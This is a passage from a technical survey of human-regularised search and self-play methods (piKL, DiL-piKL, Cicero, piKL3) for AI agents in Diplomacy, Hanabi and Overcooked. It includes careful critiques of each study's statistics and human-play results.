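Jacob and colleagues compared the clone, piKL-hedge and two unregularised searches: ordinary Hedge and *regret matching*, a similar method that SearchBot also uses. They measured how well each agent predicted individual unit orders in 226 human games, and how it scored across 700 games against six copies of the clone.

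With λ = 0.1, the agent predicted people's orders about as accurately as the clone did and scored 1.4 times as much. This held for players at all skill levels. With λ = 0.001, it beat the unregularised searches by about 5% in score and 6% in accuracy. Even the unregularised searches chose only among orders that the clone had proposed, so limiting the candidates to plausible human orders was not enough to keep an agent human-like. Of the two self-play agents, DORA predicted only 29.1% of orders and HumanDNVI-NPU only 37.8%.

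Unlike in chess and Go, search did not clearly improve on the clone's predictions. But a mild penalty raised the score even though it restricted the agent, probably because the other six players were imitations of people. An agent that predicts human-like orders from them can plan around what they will do, while an unregularised search may prepare for clever moves they never make.

A win against six copies of one agent may reflect a weakness specific to that agent, so Jacob and colleagues also ran games with all seven players drawn at random from a pool of eight agents. The pool included agents that imitate humans and agents that search for an equilibrium.

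| Agent | Average score (14.3% is par) |
|---|---|
| piKL-hedge, λ = 0.001 | 32.9% |
| Regret matching with the same networks | 31.3% |
| BRBot | 16.1% |
| SearchBot | 13.4% |
| The new clone | 7.9% |
| Blueprint, an earlier clone | 4.9% |
| DipNet with reinforcement learning | 4.7% |
| DipNet | 3.7% |

The anchor's lead over regret matching is 1.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance because each score has a standard error of 0.7 points. The networks made a far bigger difference. SearchBot, which also uses regret matching but with older networks and somewhat different search settings, scored less than half as much as regret matching with the new networks. Part of the improvement came from a better value network. Jacob and colleagues trained it to predict the older network's estimates after several more phases of human-like play, because those later estimates were more accurate.

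At λ = 0.001, the anchor's clearest benefit is that the agent plays more like people without becoming weaker. Every player in these games was a program, so they did not test how much this helps with human partners. The best λ also depends on whose behaviour the search is modelling, and later Diplomacy agents draw λ from a range of values. In the same paper, Jacob and colleagues report similar benefits from adding a human anchor to a search method for Hanabi.

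All of these searches depend on networks trained on human games. In Diplomacy, the search looks only one turn ahead, so the value network has to estimate how the rest of the game will go, and its estimates reflect how people's games tend to turn out. An agent that gets much stronger than people may reach positions where those estimates are wrong. Reinforcement learning could correct them, but Jacob and colleagues left open how well it would combine with a human-regularised search.

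## Training with human-like partners in Diplomacy

Self-play can improve on the value estimates that Jacob and colleagues' search took from human games, because the agent learns from the outcomes of strong play in a huge number of practice games. But it can also move the agent away from human conventions.

### Why a human starting point wears off

Starting self-play from networks trained on human games helps preserve human conventions less than one might hope. Once self-play begins, only the reward shapes the policy, and the agent is not rewarded for keeping the conventions it started with.

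Bakhtin and colleagues (2022) tracked this drift in no-press Diplomacy by testing agents at intervals during training. They measured each agent's score in games with six copies of HedgeBot, which adds a one-turn search to networks trained on human games, and how well the agent's policy network predicted people's orders in about 630 games held back from the clone's training. DORA started from random networks, while DNVI, a similar agent, started from networks trained on human games. Both moved away from human play during training, and both did far worse on the two measures than an agent that kept a human anchor throughout. The anchored agent's score rose considerably while its prediction accuracy stayed high.

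HumanDNVI-NPU, the earlier agent that kept using the clone to propose candidate orders, partly fixes the problem. A retrained version scored 20% in a mixed population of programs, compared with 15% for DNVI. The agents with an anchor scored 28% and 29%.

### One λ for the others and another for the agent

Bakhtin and colleagues' method, *distributional lambda piKL* (DiL-piKL), replaces the single λ of piKL-hedge with a probability distribution. It treats each player as one of several types, ranging from those that mostly pursue the score (low λ) to those that stick closely to human habits (high λ).

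One reason for mixing types is that a single λ makes large mistakes implausibly rare. Suppose the anchor gives two orders the same probability, but one is worth 0.1 less than the other. If half the players have λ = 0.1 and half have λ = 0.01, they choose the worse order about 13% of the time. A single λ of 0.054 predicts the same rate. But if the gap grows to 0.5, the mixed population still makes the mistake about once in 300 decisions, while the single λ predicts it once in 11,000.

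The agent's own λ need not match the ones it assumes for other players. Varying the two separately covers several familiar ways of playing:

| λ assumed for the others | λ the agent plays with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| very high | very high | imitation of people |
| very high | zero | best response to the clone |
| zero | zero | equilibrium without an anchor |
| a range from low to high | low | DiL-piKL as Bakhtin and colleagues use it |

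The matching game from earlier shows why this is useful. With an anchor of 60% on A and λ = 0.5, both players chose A 87% of the time and matched in 77% of games. An agent with λ = 0.01 that expects such a partner will almost always choose A, so the pair will match in 87% of games. The agent's low λ lets it consistently follow the convention set by its partner's high λ.

The agent still draws its own λ from the full distribution while it computes the equilibrium. The other players don't know its type, so it should predict their orders as responses to a typical player. The agent switches to the low λ only when it picks its real orders.

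A best response to the clone would be simpler, but it would rely on the clone's blunders. Bakhtin and colleagues argue that people make very bad moves less often than the clone does, and that an agent trained only against the clone overfits to it.

### Putting the search inside self-play

The full training method, RL-DiL-piKL, runs this search on every turn of every practice game:

1. A proposal network suggests 50 candidate sets of orders for each player.
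2. In each of 256 rounds, every player draws a λ, computes its policy from the piKL-hedge formula with that λ, and draws a set of orders from the policy. The search then updates its estimate of what each candidate would have earned against the others' orders.
3. The players choose their actual orders from the resulting policies, each with a randomly drawn λ and some extra exploration.
4. The value network learns from the positions that the search predicts, and the proposal network learns to predict the search's policies.

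For a position *s*, the value network *V* minimises

$$\frac{1}{2}\Big(V(s) - r(s) - \gamma \sum_{a} \sigma(a)\, \hat V\big(f(s,a)\big)\Big)^2$$

*a* is a combination of orders for all seven players, σ(*a*) is its probability under the search's policies, and *f*(*s*, *a*) is the position it leads to. The reward is *r*, γ discounts later rewards, and $\hat V$ is a copy of the network that stays fixed during the update. The update thus moves the estimate for a position towards the average value of what comes next, assuming everyone plays like a member of the mixed population.

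This assumption matters most in positions that need accurate play. In Diplomacy, a *stalemate line* is a defensive formation that holds against any attack as long as the defenders give the right orders. A clone sometimes gives the wrong ones, so a value network that assumes clone-like play underrates the formation. Training against stronger but still human-like play corrects this. DiL-piKL search alone, with networks trained only on human games, brought little or no improvement over ordinary Hedge.

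Both networks start as copies of networks trained on human data, and the anchor never changes. The researchers trained the anchor to imitate the orders in about 46,000 games from the website webDiplomacy, using only those of players in the top half of the ratings. The λ distribution is also fixed. Because players in the practice games use the whole range of λ, the networks learn about positions that arise from human-like play as well as from strong play.

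Bakhtin and colleagues trained two agents, Diplodocus-Low and Diplodocus-High, named after the λ values used in their training. Both played with the same search settings.

| Stage | λ values in the population | λ for the agent's own orders |
|---|---|---|
| Training Diplodocus-Low | 0.0001 and 0.1 | drawn from the same values |
| Training Diplodocus-High | 0.01 and 0.1 | drawn from the same values |
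| Playing, first turn | 0.01, 0.032, 0.1 and 0.32 | 0.01 |
| Playing, later turns | 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 | 0.0001 |

The higher values on the first turn make the agent's openings more varied and more human. After that, its own penalty is tiny. If people choose one set of orders a hundred times as often as another, a player with λ = 0.1 needs a gain of 0.46 in score before it becomes more likely to choose the rarer set, while the agent, with λ = 0.0001, needs less than 0.0005. Diplodocus therefore stays compatible with people mainly by predicting their orders and using a value network that assumes human-like play.

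The accuracy figures in the training curves are for the proposal network, which learned to predict players with a random λ. They do not measure how often the orders Diplodocus finally plays match a person's.

### What the theorems cover

Bakhtin and colleagues prove a stronger regret bound than the earlier one for piKL-hedge. For each type λ, the total regret after *T* rounds, with penalties included, is at most

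$$\frac{W^2}{4}\min\Big\{\frac{2\ln T}{\lambda},\, \eta T\Big\} + \frac{\ln n}{\eta} + \lambda\, D(u \,\|\, \tau)$$

where *W* bounds the size of the payoffs, η is the learning rate, *n* is the number of candidates and *u* gives each candidate the same probability. (The published version of the last term has the wrong sign.) The bound holds for any number of players, whatever the others do, and it no longer requires a small learning rate. Average regret therefore shrinks towards zero for every type.

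The other theorem is that in two-player zero-sum games, the players' current policies converge to a unique *Bayes–Nash equilibrium*, whereas the earlier guarantee covered only policies averaged over all rounds. In this equilibrium, each type's policy is the best response to the opponent's policy averaged over types, with the penalty included.

Neither theorem explains why Diplodocus works. As with piKL-hedge, low regret doesn't determine which convention the players reach. Even in a zero-sum game, the bound on the distance from equilibrium guarantees almost nothing at the settings used, because it contains a factor of 1/(λ*T*), which is about 39 for λ = 0.0001 and 256 rounds. The proofs also don't cover how the networks learn.

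### Two hundred games against people

The researchers then ran a tournament of 200 no-press games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one of four agents, and each agent played 50 games. The players knew that one of the seven was a program but not which one. They had five minutes per turn. The organisers paid them by the hour to remove any incentive to collude.

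BRBot, one of the four agents, is the best response to the clone. It trained with λ = 0 against players that simply followed the anchor. The table shows the agents' scores, with standard errors, in the tournament and in the population of programs. The Elo ratings adjust for the opponents' strength and the country each player had.

| Agent | Score among programs | Score among people | Elo | Rank |
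|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 28% ± 1 | 27% ± 4 | 181 | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 29% ± 1 | 26% ± 4 | 152 | 3 |
| BRBot | 18% ± 1 | 23% ± 4 | 119 | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 1 | 13% ± 3 | −20 | 32 |

The ranks cover the 43 participants, including agents, who played at least five games. The best-rated person averaged 25% over 13 games. Two people had higher averages than Diplodocus-High, but one played two games and the other only one.

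The tournament results don't reliably rank the top three agents. Diplodocus-High's lead over BRBot is 4 percentage points, with a standard error of almost 6. Its lead over DORA is 14 points, nearly three standard errors. DORA, which trained without human data, still scored close to par (14.3%), so its unfamiliar conventions did not make it helpless against people of mixed ability.

Diplodocus's lead over BRBot is much clearer among programs, but it had an advantage there. Five of the eight reference programs also used DiL-piKL, so Diplodocus's model of its opponents was unusually accurate. The contractor who ran the tournament also ended many of the first 80 or so games earlier than the rules allowed.

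Three Diplomacy experts also judged the agents without knowing which was which. Each reviewed seven games per agent, one for each country, and no two experts saw the same games.

| Question | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | Diplodocus-Low | Diplodocus-High | Diplodocus-Low |
| Most human-like | Diplodocus-High | Diplodocus-High | Diplodocus-Low |
| Preferred ally | Diplodocus-Low | Diplodocus-High | Diplodocus-Low |

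In every answer, the experts named one of the two Diplodocus agents, which is clearer evidence for the method than the tournament scores are. Otherwise, they disagreed sharply. One rated Diplodocus-Low's strength "exceptional" and another "very weak". Two experts found Diplodocus-High the most human-like. One of them also chose it as the preferred ally, but the other ranked it last as a partner because it seemed to be playing only for itself.

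The experts' comments on BRBot are more consistent. All three described support orders that were pointless or self-defeating, and one noted that it signalled friendship to every neighbour at once, so none of them could learn anything from the signal. A plausible explanation is that the clone responds well to such signals even when they make no sense, and BRBot learned to exploit this. If so, this is the overfitting that Bakhtin and colleagues had warned about. To the experts, DORA seemed to misjudge what people would do and to pick fights it couldn't win.

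### Cicero and an anchor that depends on conversation

In the full game of Diplomacy, players negotiate in private before each turn, and their promises are not binding. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) introduced Cicero, an agent for this version of the game. Cicero combines a language model that writes messages with a human-regularised search that picks orders.

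The main change to the search is in the anchor, which is a clone's prediction of each player's orders based on the board and the messages so far. If England agrees to withdraw a fleet, the anchor assigns that withdrawal a higher probability, and Cicero can plan around it.

But a clone that reads messages is easy to fool. In one position, it predicted with about 94% probability that England would ship an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium, which England had not done, and the clone now gave Belgium 85%. People rarely send such thanks in human games unless there really is an agreement, so the clone had learned that the thanks predict the move, but not that the agreement causes it. The search corrects this because it also considers what each player stands to gain. It also discounts a promise that the other player would gain from breaking, without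 any explicit lie detector.

Cicero must also account for private conversations. If it is playing Italy and tells Austria about a planned attack, its prediction of France's orders must not depend on that message. Cicero therefore runs a separate DiL-piKL search for each of the other six players, using only its conversation with that player. In each search, a network that uses less compute and takes no dialogue as input supplies orders for the remaining five players. Cicero then combines the six predictions, giving more weight to combinations of orders that tend to occur together, since other players also make agreements that it can't see.

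Finally, Cicero chooses the orders *a* with the highest value of

$$u(a) + 0.003 \ln \tau(a)$$

where *u*(*a*) is the expected score against the predicted orders. For the players in its searches, λ ranges from 0.001 to 0.3, rises when the value of the position is more uncertain, and is ten times higher on the first turn. As in Diplodocus, the anchor has a much stronger effect on the predictions than on the agent's own choice. With a weight of 0.003, it takes a gain of only about 0.014 in score to justify orders that the anchor makes a hundred times less likely. Among nearly equal options, Cicero picks the one that best fits what it and its partners have said.

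The researchers trained Cicero's 2.7-billion-parameter language model first on internet text and then on messages from about 40,000 human games. The model bases each message on the orders Cicero currently plans for itself and the orders it would like from the recipient. Cicero's messages are therefore mostly honest when it sends them, although its plans may change later in the turn. Filters remove messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or give too much away to an enemy.

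### Keeping players' choices linked during training

Simulating conversations in millions of practice games would have cost too much, so Cicero's self-play has no messages. Instead, one anchor covers the orders of all seven players together:

$$\pi(a_1,\dots,a_7) \propto \tau(a_1,\dots,a_7)\, \exp\Big(\sum_i Q_i(a_i)/\lambda\Big)$$

This joint anchor preserves the links that human negotiation creates between players' choices, without modeling the messages themselves. Cloning each player separately would lose those links, just as averaging did for the two simulated drivers who always chose the same side as each other but sometimes switched. Diplomacy has far too many combinations of orders to compute this policy exactly, so Bakhtin and colleagues approximated it by sampling, with λ = 0.03, and updated the network in small steps.

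They compared the resulting value network with one trained by the Diplodocus method, which treats players' choices as independent. Among six programs that coordinated their orders, an agent scored 55% with the joint anchor and 47% without it. Among programs that acted independently, it scored 22% with the anchor and 26% without it. A value network therefore works best when the other players coordinate as much as it learned to expect.

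### Cicero's results and what they depend on

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league with five-minute negotiation turns. Its average score was 25.8%, which placed it in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game and second among the 19 who played at least five games. The site told users in general terms that it took part in AI research, but players didn't know Cicero was in their games, and nobody identified it during play.

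The researchers also report that Cicero scored more than twice its opponents' average of 12.4%. The scores in each game sum to 100%, so the six opponents' average follows from Cicero's score and adds no new information. A more useful comparison is with 14.3%, an equal share among the seven players.

To find out which parts mattered, the researchers placed one agent among six others that imitated both the messages and the orders of human players. Each result comes from 280 games.

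| The one agent | Score among six imitation agents |
|---|---|
| Cicero | 32.0% |
| Cicero with a value network trained only on human games | 25.8% |
| Cicero sending no messages | 13.7% |
| Cicero sending no messages and ignoring those it receives | 10.8% |
| Diplodocus-High, which also ignores messages | 11.3% |
| Cicero sending about four times as many messages | 50.4% |
| The same, but without planned orders to guide its messages | 52.0% |

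Self-play with an anchor added about 6 points. Talking seems to have added much more, but the last two rows make it unclear why. Cicero's score depended on how many messages it sent, and their content made no visible difference. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that in human games, players who exchange many friendly messages are usually allies, so an imitation agent becomes friendly towards anyone who writes a lot. Against six copies of Cicero, sending four times as many messages raised the score only from 14.3% to 15.7%. Imitation agents are therefore poor substitutes for humans when testing dialogue.

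The league games provide better evidence. The researchers counted the cross-player support moves per game that matched a move the other player made. Cicero averaged 2.6, compared with 2.1 for the orders it had planned before any talk on that turn and 1.6 for the orders Diplodocus-High would have given in the same positions. The people in these games averaged 3.5. Conversation helped Cicero coordinate its orders with its partners, but people still coordinated better with one another.

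### Strategy more than persuasion

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) examined Cicero's communication more closely in 24 games, each with two to four people and copies of Cicero in the other seats. This time, the people knew that programs were present. Before each negotiation, they entered the orders they intended to give, so the researchers could later check whether a message had changed their minds.

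A copy of Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. Copies of Cicero held 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games if all players had been equally skilled. Cicero also finished with more supply centres than people did when playing most countries. As Austria, it averaged 7.9 centres and people averaged 1.0, but as Italy the averages were close, at 4.1 and 3.9.

Cicero's messages were less persuasive than people's. Wongkamjan and colleagues counted a persuasion attempt as successful when the recipient gave an order that the sender had suggested and the recipient had not already planned. People succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts with other people, and Cicero in 10.9%. These rates are approximate because they depend on a program that extracts proposed orders from messages. About 81% of the cases it flagged were genuine, and it found 72% of those that existed. The gap could reflect recipients'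 distrust of a player they suspected was an AI, as well as weaker arguments.

There are signs of such distrust. People marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of other people's. Yet the researchers estimate that 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people contained a commitment it then broke, compared with 1.5% of messages between people. The program they used to detect broken commitments was right only about half the time. People also lied to Cicero more often, labelling about 5% of their own messages to it as lies (273 messages), compared with about 2% of those to other people (45 messages).

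The researchers have weaker evidence for their conclusion that people can reliably recognise Cicero. They report an F-score, which combines the share of a player's accusations that are right with the share of programs the player finds, and it rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end. If the F-score measures success at finding programs, a player who called every opponent a program would have scored about 0.8, because most seats belonged to Cicero.

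Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games among seven copies of Cicero, three of which could send messages. These were either normal messages, only proposals about orders, or random messages from old games. Relative to random messages, the best condition added 0.2 supply centres (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8. These games don't show how much talk matters with people, because Cicero responds little to extra messages from anyone. Still, together with the persuasion rates, they suggest that Cicero owed its wins more to its strategy than to its skill in negotiation. It coordinated with people well enough to beat them, which is a lower standard than being the ally they would choose.

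### Diplomacy agents built on language models

More recent agents differ in whether they keep a human anchor. In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) keep one indirectly. They had DipNet, the earlier model trained to imitate human players, play practice games, and ran piKL-hedge on the positions with DipNet as the anchor. They then fine-tuned a language model to reproduce the resulting policies. The model chooses orders one unit at a time, given those it has already chosen, so it never has to compare all the combinations at once.

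In no-press games against a mixed set of programs, DipLLM scored 23.0% and Cicero 20.8%, both without search. Xu and colleagues estimate that DipLLM needed only 1.5% as much training data as Cicero. DipLLM depended on fine-tuning, which raised its score against six copies of DipNet from 9.9% to 29.4%. But all the opponents were programs, and Cicero played without the conversations it was built for. Xu and colleagues did not test whether the human anchor survives fine-tuning in a way that helps the agent cooperate with people.

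Other researchers rely instead on what a general language model has already learned about people. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) describes software that lets any such model play the full game from written prompts, without fine-tuning. Following the prompts, the model keeps a private diary, classifies each rival on a scale from enemy to ally, and notes whether it intends to keep its agreements. A model playing this way has probably learned a good deal about Diplomacy from its training text, but the method does not penalise it for departing from human play.

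In early tests of this kind, models that wrote fluently did not always negotiate effectively. In *SPIN-Bench* (2025), OpenAI's o1 finished its games with substantially fewer supply centres when messages were allowed. The researchers found that models often kept to simple communication patterns instead of adapting to betrayals and new alliances. Those models are now well over a year old, and current ones may negotiate much better.

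## Three regularised steps for Hanabi, and tests with human partners

In Hanabi the players share one score, so an agent can't make up for poor coordination by outplaying its partner. The usual way to train a Hanabi agent from human data is to learn a best response to a policy cloned from that data, and more elaborate methods have to beat this baseline.

### The best response to a clone

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested the baseline in a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked, where two cooks carry onions to a pot and deliver the soup. For each of five kitchens, they took about 16 games between people, split them in half and fitted a clone to each half. One clone was the agent's training partner, and the other stood in for a human during testing. The agent first trained by self-play and then gradually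 switched to playing with the first clone.

Sixty people recruited online then played all five kitchens with one of three agents. The best response to the clone earned significantly more than a self-play agent or an agent trained in a population of other learners. In one kitchen, the best response used both pots, but self-play agents used only one and waited beside it while the person filled the other.

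Its advantage was smaller with people than with the human proxy. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people learned the self-play agents' habits and worked around them, which a clone cannot do.

The baseline's main fault is that the agent overfits to quirks of the clone, as BRBot seems to have done in Diplomacy. Suppose a Hanabi clone plays its newest card whenever its partner points out a 5 among its oldest cards. The agent may learn to give this hint to get the newest card played, but a person would save the 5 and not play the newest card. Hu and colleagues add that such signals can confuse people and lead them to abandon their usual habits or even quit.

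Carroll and colleagues saw a related problem with a planning agent that computed near-optimal moves against one clone. It got stuck in loops when it played with the other clone, although both clones imitated players from the same pool. They suggested correcting a clone's errors in unfamiliar situations by collecting new games between people and the current agent. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared the paths of clones and people in three of these kitchens and found that the clones covered only some of the paths people took.

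More human data seems to help. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, a best response to a clone trained on fewer than 2,000 Hanabi games scored 19.41 with human proxies. A best response to a clone trained on about 101,000 games scored 22.59, almost as much as the proxies scored with each other (22.76). The second agent had an advantage, because the researchers had built the proxies from clones of the same games. Best responses trained on the small set also predicted only 25% of human actions, compared with 46% for the clones, so an agent can work well with a human-like partner without playing like a person.

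Agents can also be prepared for human partners without human data. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained 32 self-play agents in Overcooked and saved each at the start, middle and end of its training. They then trained one agent as the best response to all 96 versions, which differed in habits and skill. In games with 114 people, this agent delivered more dishes than a best response to a clone of human play, and people preferred it. However, the clone was weak, fitted to half of only five recorded games per kitchen. In Hanabi, which has far more conventions to cover, the same method scored only 14.01 with the human proxies in the coordination challenge.

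### A partner model with several strengths

Hu and colleagues' method, piKL3, regularises three steps: building the partner model, training the agent against it, and choosing moves during real games. It starts from the clone described earlier, which was trained on about 240,000 online games.

The first step improves the clone through search. A second network, the *belief model*, estimates the player's hidden hand from the game so far, predicting the five cards one at a time from oldest to newest. The search samples possible hands from this model, plays the game out many times for each legal action, and averages the results to get the action's value, $Q(a)$. The usual formula, $\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$, combines this value with the clone's probability, $\tau(a)$, to give a policy that is stronger than the clone but still anchored to it.

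The researchers use this search to produce a new set of games:

1. They train the belief model on games that the current policy plays with itself.
2. They draw a separate λ for each player in each new game.
3. Both players search on every turn, with the human clone as the anchor.
4. After 250,000 games, a new network learns to imitate the recorded play. It receives the approximate λ as an input, so it can play at different strengths.

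The steps can be repeated, using the new network to play out the simulated games, but one round was enough in Hanabi. The anchor would remain the original clone in every round, to keep the partner model from drifting from human conventions.

The values of λ cluster around 1, 2, 5 and 10 points, which are strong penalties. If people choose one action ten times as often as another, the rarer one must be worth 2.3 points more to become equally likely at λ = 1, and 23 points more at λ = 10. The search at λ = 10 therefore changes little except where a mistake would lose many points. For example, losing the last life late in a game can reduce the score by 15 points, which is enough to shift the odds by a factor of 4.5.

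The new model was already much better than the clone, which averaged 19.72 with a copy of itself. The new model averaged 21.81 when given a λ of about 10, and 22.66 when given a λ of about 1. All three scores are well above the 15.88 that people averaged in the original games, so the model seems to represent good and very good players, and hardly any beginners.

Each turn used 10,000 simulated continuations, and a full game took about five minutes to generate on one graphics processor. The whole set took 500 processors 42 hours. To reduce the computation, each player searched as if its partner were not searching. This assumption was false, but it was a reasonable approximation because both players stayed close to the same clone.

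### A best response with a human tie-break

In the second step, the agent learns to play with the new partner model, whose λ setting changes at random from game to game. The training method is *Q-learning*, which estimates the total future reward of each action from the rewards and estimates that follow it. Let $s_t$ be everything the agent has observed by turn *t*, $r_t$ the reward, γ the discount on later rewards and τ the original human clone. The update is

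$$Q(s_t, a_t) \leftarrow r_t + \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1}, a^*)$$

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \big[\,Q(s_{t+1}, a) + \lambda \ln \tau(a \mid s_{t+1})\,\big]$$

Ordinary Q-learning is the case λ = 0, where $a^*$ is the action with the highest estimated value. With the extra term, $a^*$ is the action that maximises $\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$. The agent uses the same rule to pick its moves, apart from some random exploration during training.

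The human term affects which action the agent chooses but is not part of the reward. *Q* therefore remains an estimate of points, and the agent does not plan ahead to avoid positions where it would have to depart from human play.

Hu and colleagues set λ to 0.1 here, far lower than in the first step. They say the term is meant to regularise and to break ties between actions with nearly equal values.

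For example, suppose the partner should play a red 1, which is their only red card and their only 1. The agent can hint "red" or "one". The partner model responds well to both, but people in this position hint "red" ten times as often. With illustrative values, the choice looks like this:

| Hint | Estimated value, *Q* | How often people choose it | 0.1 × ln τ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Red" | 18.30 | 60% | −0.05 | 18.25 |
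| "One" | 18.35 | 6% | −0.28 | 18.07 |

An agent trained without the human term would hint "one" for a gain of 0.05 points, which might be only an estimation error or a quirk of the partner model. With the term, it would hint "red", because "one" would have to be worth at least 0.1 × ln 10 ≈ 0.23 points more to overcome the human preference. If "one" also pointed out a second useful card and was worth half a point more, the agent would choose it. The term cannot help the agent choose between two equivalent colours, because the clone learned from shuffled colours.

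The resulting agent averaged between 22.99 and 23.34 with the partner model, depending on the model's λ setting. At every setting, this was more than the model scored with a copy of itself.

### Search to catch blunders

A real partner will sometimes do things that the partner model never did in training, and the agent's network may then respond badly. The third step adds a search during play to catch the worst of these mistakes, since simulating a few turns is often enough to show that a move loses the game.

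This search uses the trained agent as its anchor, so the human clone no longer has any direct influence. It assumes that the partner follows a version of the partner model without the λ input, since a stranger's strength is unknown. With λ = 2, an action that the agent is ten times less likely to take than its first choice must be worth 4.6 points more to overtake it, so the search leaves most decisions unchanged.

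It runs 5,000 simulated continuations per turn. A player has at most 20 legal actions, so each action gets at least 250. Judging by how much full-game scores vary, the sampling error for each action is roughly 0.2 points, which is small compared with λ. Errors in the partner model or the belief model could be much larger.

### One game with each partner

Hu and colleagues compared piKL3 with a baseline trained as a best response to the original clone, with no human term in training and no search during play. This baseline averaged 23.19 when paired with the clone. They take such a high score with a mediocre partner as a sign of overfitting, but a strong player could also score that high by preventing many of the clone's mistakes.

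In the first study, 56 people played one game with each of three partners, in random order: the baseline, piKL3 and a human expert. The researchers recruited these testers through games forums, social media and Discord groups. The experts had each played Hanabi for more than 500 hours. The website had no chat, and all players had random usernames. Both agents paused for longer when several moves looked about equally good, which made them harder to recognise as agents.

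The table shows average scores with standard errors. The testers rated their own skill.

| Testers | With a human expert | With the baseline | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (56) | 14.54 ± 1.47 | 16.73 ± 1.27 | 17.18 ± 1.28 |
| Newcomers (2) | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 10.00 ± 7.07 |
| Beginners (17) | 9.12 ± 2.65 | 14.82 ± 2.42 | 14.47 ± 2.63 |
| Intermediate (23) | 14.57 ± 2.27 | 19.48 ± 1.64 | 18.52 ± 1.79 |
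| Experts (14) | 23.14 ± 0.60 | 16.93 ± 2.41 | 19.29 ± 2.14 |

The study found no real difference between the two agents. Over 56 games, piKL3 scored 25 more points in total than the baseline, and 20 of these came from a single newcomer's game. Without the two newcomers, both agents average 17.4.

Hu and colleagues also conclude that both agents outperformed the human experts, but this is less certain across all testers than it sounds. The agents led by 2.2 and 2.6 points, with a standard error of about 1.9 if we treat the games as independent. A test comparing each tester's own games could be more precise, but the researchers don't report one.

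The evidence is better for ordinary players. The 42 testers who were not experts averaged 11.7 with a human expert, 16.7 with the baseline and 16.5 with piKL3. Both agents' leads over the human expert are more than two standard errors, although this grouping was chosen after seeing the results. It makes sense that the agents suited these players, since the clone was trained on games from a general games website. The experts mostly learned their conventions in specialist communities, and many rarely play the two-player game with strangers.

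But the study had no agent trained without human data, so it can't show that human data was the reason. A casual player may do badly with an expert because the expert's hints assume conventions the player has never learned. Any agent that gave plain, literal hints might avoid this problem.

Pairs of experts averaged 23.14, well ahead of experts paired with either agent. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the few well-known sets of conventions that experts share. The gap is the study's clearest evidence of how much a shared convention helps, and neither agent had fully learned the one these experts used.

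The large standard errors probably reflect games in which the team lost all three lives and scored zero. The scores with piKL3 vary about as much as they would if this happened to a fifth of the teams and the rest averaged 22. Differences between partners may therefore mostly reflect how often teams lost all three lives.

### Repeated games with experts

Hu and colleagues expected piKL3 to have a clearer advantage with strong players, so they ran a second study with experts only. Each expert alternated between the two agents for up to 20 games and knew which one was playing. The experts earned $0.60 per point.

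| Result | With the baseline (111 games) | With piKL3 (113 games) | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 21.21 ± 0.59 | 22.23 ± 0.52 | 0.097 |
| Perfect games | 22.5% ± 4.0 | 31.9% ± 4.4 | 0.058 |

Both differences favour piKL3, but neither is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level. The p-values appear to come from one-sided tests, which count only differences in the expected direction. Two-sided tests based on the published standard errors give p-values of about 0.19 for the score and 0.11 for perfect games. The two measures come from the same games, so they are not independent evidence.

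A one-point improvement would still matter. Hu and colleagues note that in training, going from 20 points to 21 takes about as much time and data as reaching 20 from scratch. But with scores this variable, a study would need about 500 games with each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference at the usual two-sided significance threshold.

Experts scored higher with both agents here than in the first study, and the gap between the agents was smaller. This may be because the experts had time to learn each agent's habits, as Carroll and colleagues' participants seem to have done. If so, repeated games partly measure how well people adjust to an agent, including one that confuses them at first. The first study also had different players and incentives, so the comparison is only suggestive.

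Even a significant result would not have shown which part of piKL3 helped, because the baseline lacked the agent's stronger partner model, its human term in training and its search during play. Search often improves play by itself, and here it was anchored to the trained agent, not to human play. Hu and colleagues say they lacked the budget to test the parts separately. Of the three, the human term in training most directly breaks ties in favour of human conventions, but its effect on games with people is unknown.

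The baseline learned from the same 240,000 human games. The studies therefore compare two ways of using human data, and give little evidence of how much the data itself contributes. Hu and colleagues left out agents trained without human data because those agents had scored about 16 when paired with a similar clone, against about 23 for piKL3 and the baseline. That comparison favours agents that trained with such a clone.

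### Later studies

Nobody appears to have repeated these studies or tested another human-regularised Hanabi agent with people. The coordination challenge uses regularised self-play to build its human proxies and leaves games between the proxies and people for future work. Chirra and colleagues regularised a Hanabi agent toward a program that follows written human conventions, but tested it only with other programs.

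*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) studied other kinds of Hanabi agents with people, as part of an effort to develop questionnaires about how cooperative a partner seems. Each of the 94 participants played two games with another person, two with a rule-based agent and two with a reinforcement learning agent.

Such questionnaires measure how people feel about an agent, which Hu and colleagues' studies did not. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) found that a Hanabi team's final score only weakly predicted how much the person liked the agent. In Strouse and colleagues' Overcooked study, people preferred the best response to a clone over an agent trained in a population, although the two did not differ significantly in dishes delivered. piKL3 could therefore be a better or worse partner than the baseline in ways its score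 does not show.

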